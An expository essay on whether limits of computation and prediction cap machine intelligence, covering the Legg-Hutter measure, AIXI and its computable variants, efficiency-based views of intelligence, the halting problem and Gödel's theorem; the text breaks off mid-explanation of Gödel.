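# Whether the Limits of Computation and Prediction Put a Ceiling on Machine Intelligence

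## The question and the ideas it needs

A machine can play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Two players take turns marking a grid of nine squares, and the first to fill a line of three wins. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which they can fill the grid, so a computer can check them all in a moment. It works backwards from the finished boards, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. On its own turns it chooses the move with the highest value, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the move with the lowest. A machine that plays this way never loses, however much computing power its opponent has.

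Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of such games. He argues that this world clearly has a maximum level of intelligence, which a player could not exceed by being faster. What counts as "perfect" play still depends on the scoring, because two players who never lose can differ in how many traps they set for a careless opponent.

The real world is much more complex than tic-tac-toe, but it also has limits. No program can solve certain problems, others take too long to solve, and some events depend on details that nobody can measure. The question is whether these limits create a level of intelligence beyond which more intelligence gains nothing, as there is in tic-tac-toe. Such a level might lie just above human ability, or so far above it that it makes no practical difference.

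### Algorithms, agents and predictions

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that someone can follow step by step without understanding why they work. Long division and the method for tic-tac-toe are both examples. Mathematicians used the idea for centuries without an exact definition. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* includes a passage in which Matuschak and Nielsen say the notion was still "pretty vague" in 1928, when people often carried out algorithms with pencil and paper. Alan Turing needed a more exact definition to answer David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could settle any given statement of logic.

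His answer, in 1936, was an imaginary device that we now call a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or a blank, and a head that reads one square at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a finite table of rules specifies either that the machine stops or which symbol it writes, whether the head moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing also showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape begins with a description of that other machine. A laptop does much the same when it runs the programs its owner installs, except that its memory is finite.

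An agent is anything that observes, acts, and does better or worse as a result. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the usual formal model. The agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The observation may reveal only part of what is going on, and the reward carries some information about the task. In tic-tac-toe, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward comes only at the end. Hutter uses a definition he worked out with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a program that plays flawless tic-tac-toe but can do nothing else isn't very intelligent.

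A prediction is a statement in advance about what an agent will observe, and the more useful predictions come with probabilities. Agents need predictions because, to choose an action, they have to compare what would follow from each option. The tic-tac-toe machine, unusually, doesn't need to forecast its opponent's reply, because there are few enough replies for it to check them all and prepare for the worst. Doctors, investors and generals can't do this, so how well they act depends heavily on how well they predict. This is why limits on prediction are relevant to intelligence.

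### The Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis connects the informal idea of an algorithm with Turing's exact one. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* attributes to Turing, a Turing machine can compute any mathematical function whose values can be obtained by an effective method. A method is "effective" if a human being could carry it out without any insight or ingenuity, regardless of how efficient it is. The converse is easy to show, since a Turing machine's program is itself a set of instructions that a patient person could follow. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion, but it lets mathematicians replace claims about what methods exist with claims about what Turing machines can do.

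An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that people often misunderstand the Church-Turing thesis, particularly in the philosophy of mind. It differs from the physical Church-Turing thesis, a stronger claim that a Turing machine can calculate everything that happens in nature, including in brains. Hutter assumes the physical version, though he says his arguments rarely depend on it. Genewein and colleagues assume something close to it, which they call widely accepted but disputed. They cite the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly uncomputable physics.

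The physical thesis lets us apply theorems about computation to AI. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues as follows. An intelligent machine acts only because it runs a program. The machine is a physical system, so some physical process calculates whatever the program calculates. By the physical thesis, a Turing machine could calculate the same thing. We may therefore treat the program as a Turing machine, so the intelligent machine can do only what some Turing machine can do. Someone who rejects the physical thesis can reject that conclusion, but would then have to explain where in nature the extra computational power comes from.

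Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that the original thesis makes an idealised human, one with unlimited time and paper, equivalent to a universal Turing machine. Such a person could work through the program of any future AI by hand and get the same outputs. Any advantage a machine has over us must therefore come from what it computes with the time and memory it actually has, and from which programs it runs, rather than from the range of functions it could compute given unlimited time.

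### Limits and ceilings

Five sorts of limit come up in the debate:

- A computability limit is a limit on what any program can do, however much time and memory it has; for example, no program can tell of every other program whether it will eventually stop.
- A complexity limit is a limit on how fast any program can solve a solvable problem as the problem grows.
- Physical limits on computing come from facts such as the speed of light, the energy it costs to erase information, and the amount of information that fits into a finite space.
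- Chaos and missing data limit forecasts, because small errors of measurement grow until the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages, and the time at which this happens is the prediction horizon.
- Logic limits predictors even when their data are perfect, for instance when the thing they predict can read the forecast and do the opposite.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, treats unpredictability in physical systems and incompleteness in logic as independent constraints on an intelligent system. It makes sense to separate them, because better thermometers slightly extend how far ahead a weather forecast can predict but don't help with a logical contradiction.

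Complexity limits need more caution than the others. Most results describe the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of a given size, and a heuristic (a method that often gives good answers without a guarantee for every instance) may still do well on the instances that come up in practice. Many supposed limits also rest on a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that a problem has no algorithm faster than some bound. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a well-known one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. It therefore matters whether mathematicians have proved that a problem is hard, only assume it, or have since shown it to be false.

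"Ceiling" is also ambiguous. A task ceiling is the best possible result on one task. Yampolskiy's example is checkers, which researchers solved in 2007. A program with the complete solution can't improve at the game, but it may still have much room to improve at chemistry, so a task ceiling doesn't imply any limit on intelligence in general.

A resource-bound ceiling is the best performance possible with a fixed amount of computing, memory and data. Suppose a chess program gets one second per move. The ceiling is the best play that any program could manage in that time on that computer. A good program will usually play better with an hour per move, so the one-second ceiling is not a limit on chess play in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives an example on a larger scale. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. If a superintelligence that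 ran on a whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that ran on a single star, ours would stay below that higher level for a very long time, even with the best possible hardware and algorithms.

An absolute ceiling is a level of intelligence that no agent could exceed with any amount of resources. An agent at that level would not always get its way. Ord explains that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, and that it could still lose an unbalanced game. If it started a chess game without its queen and rooks, a decent club player would probably beat it. We also could not infer from an absolute ceiling where real machines stop. AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, is uncomputable, so every actual machine falls short of it by some unknown amount.

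How much a ceiling matters depends on the headroom, which is the distance between human performance and the ceiling. There is no headroom in tic-tac-toe, which a careful adult can play perfectly, but there is a lot in chess, where no grandmaster can beat the best engines.

### The disputed claim

One claim that bears on the whole dispute is that computability and complexity limits restrict data processing, not intelligence. On this view, the theorems concern how many steps it takes to turn an input into an output, or whether any number of steps would be enough. A system that runs into these limits is no less intelligent for it, just as a mathematician is no less intelligent because she can't multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in her head.

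Yampolskiy comes close to this position. He accepts that undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, will stay undecidable, but he denies that a system must solve them to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also argues that if P and NP differ (roughly, if some problems have answers that are easy to check but no fast method of solution, which nobody has proved), then better answers to certain problems will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* takes a similar view for a different reason. It says that people who cite intractability as a bound on AI usually don't show why it is relevant, and suspects that if they tried, results from complexity theory would prove mostly irrelevant.

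Yampolskiy was replying to Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which took the limits more seriously. Walsh grants that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI gets by on heuristics. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that some classes of problem will defeat even a superhuman intelligence that settles for approximate answers. Keith Adams, writing for the investment firm Pebblebed in 2026, goes further. He says mathematics has no solid concept of intelligence, so he treats hardness as the technical concept that can shed light on intelligence's limits. His claim about mathematics is overstated, because Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is mathematical and people have proved theorems about it, although it is fair to doubt that it captures what everyone means by the word.

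The answer depends a good deal on how intelligence is defined. In *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, said that intelligence is ultimately the ability to process information from all possible sources and use it to predict the future and adapt to it. This definition makes processing information part of intelligence itself, whereas Legg and Hutter define intelligence by how well an agent does, and processing information is a means to that.

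### From Good's paper to 2026

The best-known version of the idea that machines might leave human intelligence far behind comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good called it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within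 the twentieth century.

Good's argument does not include a stopping point. Hans Bremermann had already conjectured, in *Self-Organizing Systems* (1962), that physics sets a maximum rate at which any data-processing system, artificial or living, can process bits. Nearly half a century later, the philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a full philosophical treatment in *The Singularity*, and limits in the space of possible intelligences were among the obstacles he considered. Hutter took up that obstacle in 2012 and asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway exponential growth in its intelligence would follow.

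The Asilomar principles, a 2017 set of guidelines for AI research, noted that there was no consensus on the upper limits of AI capabilities and advised against strong assumptions about them. Conn took this as a reason to assume, for now, that there are no limits. That is also a rather strong assumption, though it may be a prudent one for planning.

By 2026 the subject had become a practical one for the companies that build these systems. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring that it reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They consider it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems. They are also firm that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing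 nor all-powerful, and they list limits that would bind it, from the speed of light to the halting problem. But they concede that it is hard to determine from these limits whether such a system could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

Ord argues that Good's intelligence explosion might stop long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm, the training data or some flaw in the system that started it. He sees a related mistake when people sometimes assume that it would stop only at those limits, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If it did stop earlier, two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels, and anyone forecasting what either system could do would first have to work out which limit it had hit.

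## Whether a scale of intelligence has a top

Whether intelligence has an upper limit depends partly on how we measure it. Physicists can say that temperature has a lowest possible value and that length has no greatest one because they agree on what the two scales measure. AI researchers have not agreed on what a scale of intelligence should measure, but the most mathematically developed scale does have a top.

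### The Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. It gives each agent π a score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.
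- $\mu$ is an environment, which includes both a world and a task, because the environment supplies the rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that some program can simulate.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

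The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. Hutter calls this weighting inspired by Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The weighting also makes it possible to average over all computable environments, since there are infinitely many of them and an ordinary average can't count each one equally.

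Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and so weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets 0.9 in the first, 0.4 in the second and 0 in the third, for a score of 0.45 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.55. A generalist gets 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, for a score of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The generalist scores higher even though the specialist does better in the environment with the most weight.

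The score can't exceed 1, even with infinitely many environments. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular 10-bit program is $2^{-10}$, which is exactly the weight of an environment with that program. The theory uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so a sequence of tosses can produce at most one program. Because the outcomes exclude one another, their chances add up to at most 1, and so do the weights. The reward in any environment is also at most 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

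The upper limit on scores is partly a convention, because Legg and Hutter chose to cap the rewards. Without the cap, scores could be arbitrarily high. The formula also has no term for computation time. Hutter asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if it makes the same choices faster. This measure gives both the same score, even if the slower one needs a billion years of calculation for each move.

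### How AIXI reaches the maximum

A score can have a limit that no agent reaches. Suppose an agent may claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/n on day n: 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. Whichever day the agent picks, the next day would have been better, so there is no best policy. To avoid this, the theory needs either a fixed time horizon or a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Genewein and colleagues point out that there is no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones, so someone has to choose the weighting.

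Given such a choice, and finitely many actions at each step, a best policy exists. The formula can be read as a lottery in which an environment is drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, and the agent is placed in it without being told which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than 1, sometimes no environment is drawn and the agent earns nothing.) The agent's expected reward in this lottery is its Legg-Hutter score, so an agent that maximizes this expected reward gets the highest possible score. AIXI is by definition the agent that does this.

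AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and uses each one's weight as its starting probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers that of the others, using the standard rule for updating probabilities. It then looks ahead like the tic-tac-toe machine, but instead of assuming the worst reply, it averages over all the replies its hypotheses allow and takes the action with the highest average total reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because actions that reduce its uncertainty often lead to more reward later and so are already part of its plan. It stops exploring once it is certain enough.

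AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. A chess program would beat it in their first game, because AIXI would still be learning the rules. Genewein and colleagues say that a specialised algorithm may also do better on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set of tasks broadens, provided both have the same data. They add that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the fair comparison is with the method that trains a language model, not the finished model.

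### Chess, Go and a change of units

Hutter uses games to explain how a top can exist and still be out of reach. In a world of tic-tac-toe, players can reach it easily. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which one could find in principle by working backwards, but this would take far too long. Intelligence in a chess world therefore has a theoretical upper bound, which players approach in practice without reaching. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player but probably not an optimal Go player, and he notes that it is easy to invent a game too big for any computer our universe could hold.

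AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, whereas a big enough computer could play perfect chess. According to Hutter, machines in a computable universe could get closer and closer to AIXI's score, as chess programs do to perfect play. He also considers whether the real world is so much richer than chess that the scale of intelligence has no upper bound, but he says such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

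Could intelligence explode if it has an upper bound? Hutter imagines a steady improvement in chess programs, in which the optimal program has intelligence I = 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t. Nothing explodes here, because the programs improve at a constant rate and then stop. But someone could measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I) instead. If the whole process takes one year, the two scales compare as follows:

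| Date | Original score, I | New score, 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | 1 |
| 2 July | 0.5 | 2 |
| 25 November | 0.9 | 10 |
| 28 December | 0.99 | 100 |
| 31 December, mid-afternoon | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 31 December, midnight | 1 | infinite |

On the new scale, intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time, which is what Hutter means by a singularity, even though the programs and their games are the same as before. He doubts that this is a real explosion and finds the original scale more plausible. On that scale, an increase of 0.001 is always a small improvement, and perfect play is 1,000 times as intelligent as play that scores 0.001, rather than infinitely more intelligent.

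The trick also works in reverse. If a scale x starts at 1 and has no upper limit, then 1 − 1/x turns it into a scale that never passes 1. So we can't tell whether intelligence has a limit from whether the numbers do. It is better to ask whether some agent ranks at least as high as every other, because this kind of rescaling keeps the agents in the same order and so can't change the answer. There is such an agent under the Legg-Hutter measure, but not under some other proposals, such as Jiří Wiedermann's infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems.

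Chess ratings are an example of an unbounded scale laid over a bounded one. A player's expected score against a given opponent lies between 0 and 1, with a draw counting as half a point. Under the usual Elo formula, an expected score of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, 0.99 to about 800 and 0.999 to about 1,200. The formula has no highest rating, but a perfect player would still have a finite lead over any opponent who sometimes managed a draw, because the perfect player's expected score would be less than 1.

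No choice of units can settle how much a given improvement matters. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage on the Legg-Hutter scale might decide who survives or who gets to transform the universe. He compares this to sports decided by split seconds, but admits that the analogy is weak. The formula is another reason to take small differences seriously. An environment that needs a 100-bit program adds at most $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, to an agent's score. If a world like ours needs a long program, two agents could differ enormously in what they achieve here and still have almost the same score. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top of the scale, but even if we were, better agents might still have much to gain.

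### The best program for a fixed budget

AIXI reaches the top of the scale with unlimited computing. A much simpler argument shows that there is also a top for any fixed amount of computing. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, replied that it depends on what one means by intelligence, as it would for strength. But he said that something has to be the smartest if the amount of computing is fixed, because there are only finitely many ways to choose $10^{40}$ operations, and one of them must be best under any notion of "best".

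There are 2 strings of one bit, 4 of two bits and 8 of three bits, so there are at most 14 programs with three bits or fewer. If each has a score, at least one has the highest. The same reasoning works for a limit of a trillion bits and for any kind of score. This makes the argument hard to dispute, but it also means that we learn little from it. We can't use it to work out how good the best program is or how to find it, and even among programs of 1,000 bits or fewer there are about $10^{301}$ candidates.

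The existence of a best program for each budget doesn't establish whether there is an absolute ceiling. A bigger budget never lowers the best possible score, since all the smaller programs are still available. But as the budget n grows, the best score might follow 1 − 1/n, getting ever closer to 1 without reaching it, or it might grow like the logarithm of n and pass every limit. Christiano thought that with unlimited computing and unlimited program length there is probably no upper bound. He added that for a particular goal there is still an optimal way for "a little box embedded in the universe" to behave. To find it, the box would almost certainly have to simulate every universe it might be in. He guessed that the time this takes grows doubly exponentially, which would make the search far too slow for any physical machine. Under doubly exponential growth, a problem of size 5 might take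 $2^{32}$ steps, about four billion, and a problem of size 10 would take $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits.

Hutter had already designed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose each action. Each program must output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. AIXItl first searches through proofs up to some maximum length and keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward. It then runs all of these programs at every step and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl is at least as good, in Hutter's sense, as any program within the limits that passes the proof test.

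AIXItl takes on the order of $t \times 2^{l}$ steps to choose each action. Even if programs are limited to 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text and far too short for a useful program, there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, candidates. A computer that ran a trillion of them every second would need 40 billion years to choose a single action, and each further bit doubles the time. Genewein and colleagues say that such brute-force methods need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. Less wasteful approximations exist, such as one published by Joel Veness and colleagues in 2011 that learned simple games, including a small version of Pac-Man, without being given the rules. AIXItl's running time therefore reflects its particular method and doesn't show that every good program takes a lot of computation to find.

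### Why the choice of reference machine matters

An environment's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, or more precisely on which universal Turing machine runs the programs. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long on one machine might need 500 bits on another. Mathematicians often treat this as harmless because any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, which is a program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes every complexity by at most a constant.

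For pure prediction, the constant does little damage, since it adds only a limited number of errors and new data gradually correct a bad starting guess. An agent has a harder problem because its actions affect which data it gets. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter used this to construct a reference machine on which AIXI behaves very badly. On that machine, one of the simplest hypotheses is that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever.

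Suppose the routine is to sit still, which earns a reward of 0.1, and AIXI gives the threat a probability of 99%. If AIXI moves, it expects a reward of 0 in 99% of cases and at most 1 in the rest, for an average of at most 0.01. So it sits still, and never finds out that the threat was empty, because it could only find out by moving. This agent does nothing, yet it has the highest possible intelligence by the standard of its own reference machine.

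Leike and Hutter also proved the converse, that for any computable policy there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, doesn't set AIXI apart either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because for any policy we can describe an environment that gives reward only for doing exactly what that policy does, so no other policy does as well in every environment. Hutter, who devised AIXI, concluded with Leike that their result "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

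Because of this, we can't determine by mathematics alone which agent is at the top of the scale, though some agent still has the highest score on each reference machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that developers could address this by training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as they can collect. That seems sensible for building useful systems, but people's judgement about which sources are interesting would then help to decide what counts as intelligent.

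Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that there is a more basic problem. AI theory separates software from the hardware that interprets it, much as Descartes separated mind from body, and Bennett calls this computational dualism. He writes the relationship as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the interpreter and $f_3$ is the world in which the results count. AIXI is the best choice of $f_1$ for one particular $f_2$. The same software behaves differently with a different interpreter, so on his view nobody can say objectively how intelligent software is by itself.

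Bennett instead treats the agent as part of its environment and describes it only by its inputs and outputs. The agent's physical make-up determines its "vocabulary", the facts it can register or express. A task consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them, and a policy is a statement that narrows down the outputs. Several policies may fit the same task. Bennett chooses the "weakest", meaning the one compatible with the most other statements, because he thinks explanations should be no more specific than necessary.

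Suppose a task has 40 correct outputs and two policies both pick out exactly those. The first is compatible with only those 40 statements and the second with 1,000. On Bennett's account, the second is more likely to still work when the agent meets a larger task that includes this one. He calls the difference, here 960, the utility of intelligence for the task. It measures how much the agent can gain by choosing its policy well. His upper bound on intelligence is the vocabulary that maximizes this utility, together with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary.

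Bennett says that nobody can reach this bound in practice. His guarantee relies on a vocabulary that contains every possible fact, but real systems are finite, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than researchers have supposed. It is hard to judge how much more limited, because we can't infer from an unattainable bound how close a real system could get. His proof also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because he takes the environment to favor no goal over another. Like the choice of a reference machine, this is an assumption about which tasks matter, and someone who rejects it has no reason to regard his bound as more objective than AIXI's.

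### An agent outside its own world

AIXI has another problem that no choice of reference machine can fix. All of its hypotheses are computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it can't consider itself as part of its environment, or consider other agents of the same kind. It treats the world as separate from itself, connected only by the actions it sends and the observations and rewards it receives. Such an agent would have no accurate way to represent that its own hardware is part of the world and could overheat or be unplugged.

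Hutter imagines a virtual world in which competing agents get more and more computing power, and argues that evolutionary pressure would push them towards a society of AIXIs. He therefore proposes studying AIXI to learn what such a society might be like. But the Legg-Hutter measure includes only computable environments, and a society of AIXIs isn't one, so an agent could have the maximum score without any guarantee about how well it would do among its equals.

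In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, extended the theory to agents that are part of the world they model. In their framework an agent predicts its own future actions as well as its observations, and its hypotheses include worlds that contain other universal agents. Genewein and colleagues say that this addresses both problems. However, it may not restore a single best agent, because how well a policy does in a world with other agents depends on what they do. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even on average against every opponent, but always choosing paper does better against an opponent who always picks rock. No strategy is best against every opponent, so ranking agents would also require specifying their opponents.

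### Intelligence as efficiency

Legg and Hutter measure how much reward an agent gets. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, or how little experience it needs before it can handle something unfamiliar. The difference matters because a system with enough experience can do well with very little insight. Bennett's extreme case is a lookup table, which can predict accurately once it has seen every example.

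The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), with Chollet as benchmark designer, describes the newest test based on this idea. The test consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers measure intelligence by comparing the number of actions a player takes to solve a game it has never seen with the number people take. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%, whereas people could solve all the games. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so those scores are a poor guide to the current gap between AI and people.

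A measure like this has an optimum. Suppose the exit from a room is behind one of seven doors and there are no clues. A player who never opens the same door twice needs four tries on average, and nobody can do better, however intelligent they are. Now suppose the doors stand in a row and each wrong door has an arrow pointing towards the exit. A player who notices the arrows can start in the middle and halve the possibilities each time, which takes at most three tries and about 2.4 on average. Intelligence helps in the second room because the player has to notice the arrows and use them well, but nobody can beat that average.

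*ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool use. Like AIXI's, its optimum is therefore a limit on how much an agent can get out of its experience when it has unlimited time to think. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI's prediction method, Solomonoff induction, is the most data-efficient possible on average over all computable environments. If they're right, and if intelligence means efficiency, then more computing can bring a machine closer to the optimum but never past it.

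Chollet has since stated this view more directly in an online post, which Towell quotes in the essay *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The post describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet thinks it is a mistake to imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, as if intelligence were a tower that one could always build higher. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which brings only marginal improvement once the ball is close to a perfect sphere. If the best possible player needs 20 actions to solve a game, a player who needs 40 can save 20 actions, but one who needs 22 can save only two.

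Hector Zenil of King's College London goes further and includes a top in his definition of superintelligence. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. By this definition, no superintelligence could outdo another at those two things. He excludes random events, which even an ideal system could not predict.

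Towell agrees that efficiency has an optimum but denies that there is one optimum for all purposes. He appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no algorithm is best across all possible problems. The theorem weights every possible problem equally, and most of those have no pattern to learn, so it doesn't apply directly to a measure that favours simple environments. Still, he is right that the optimum depends on which problems we count and how heavily. *ARC-AGI-3* includes only games that people could solve and limits them to ideas such as objects, basic geometry and gravity. A player could be nearly perfect at these games but much worse at other things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that tests of this kind might measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

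Towell also argues that intelligence has many dimensions. One is how many interacting variables a mind can consider at once. He thinks people can manage around seven, and that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded where people had failed because it could process a whole network of interactions at once. He argues that writing things down doesn't remove the human limit, because a notebook can store 500 variables but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. If he is right, one agent might learn from the fewest examples while another handles the most variables. Someone would have to decide how much each ability counts before either agent could be placed at the top of a common scale.

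## Problems that no program can solve

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out AIXI's choices exactly. The best-known task that no program can do is the halting problem, which is to work out from a program's text and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Some cases are easy. A program that counts to ten and then quits will stop, and one that repeatedly prints "hello", with no instruction to quit, will run forever.

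Other cases require very difficult mathematics. In a few minutes, a beginner could write a program that tries positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stops if it finds that $a^n + b^n = c^n$. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no such numbers exist, which would mean the program never stops. Nobody proved this until Andrew Wiles did in 1994, more than 300 years later.

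### Why no program can check them all

In a 1936 paper, Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no program can get every case right. His proof begins by supposing that such a program exists.

1. Call the program Checker. You give it the text of any program, along with an input for that program. After a finite time it outputs either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. A program's text is only a string of characters, so one program can take another's text as its input. It can even take its own, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code.
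3. Now write a second program, called Contrary, that contains a copy of Checker. When you give Contrary the text of some program P, it uses Checker to find out what P would do with P's own text as input. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Give Contrary its own text. Checker must now work out what Contrary does with Contrary's text, which is exactly what is happening. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever. If it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
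5. Checker is wrong either way, which contradicts step 1. Anyone who had Checker could easily write Contrary, so Checker can't exist.

The university notes *Lecture 5* use a variation in which the second program outputs the opposite of whatever P outputs. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, where each entry is the output of that row's program for that column's text. The new program differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on down the diagonal, so it can't be any of the rows. The argument doesn't depend on speed or memory, so a better computer wouldn't help.

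### What a program can still settle

The proof shows that no program is right about every case, but for any particular case, some program is right. Suppose one program always outputs "stops" and another always outputs "runs forever". One of them is right about any given case, even if we don't know which. So a problem can be undecidable only if it consists of infinitely many questions.

A practical checker would therefore have a third output, "don't know". It could run a program for an hour to see whether it stops. It could also look for repetition, because a program that gets no new input and returns to exactly the same state will loop forever. If neither method worked, it could search for a proof, like the one Wiles found.

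These methods can go quite far. A Turing machine with two symbols and five internal states has about 17 trillion possible rule tables. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which of these machines stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine that stops takes so many steps that nobody could write out the number in ordinary digits.

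No program can calculate even an upper limit on these record times for every number of states. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running each machine for that many steps, because any machine still running after that would never stop.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could settle every halting question by running the program until it stops or repeats a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

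### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel had found a similar limit on mathematical proof five years before Turing's paper. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a computer to check any proof. A formal system is consistent if no statement has both a proof and a disproof. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) describes the first incompleteness theorem as showing that any commonly used mathematical system has statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. More precisely, the theorem applies to every consistent formal system that includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers.

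For a system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G that means, roughly, "G has no proof in F". If G had a proof in F, G would be false, so F would contain a proof of a false statement. Therefore, if every statement with a proof in F is true, G has no proof in F, and so G is true.

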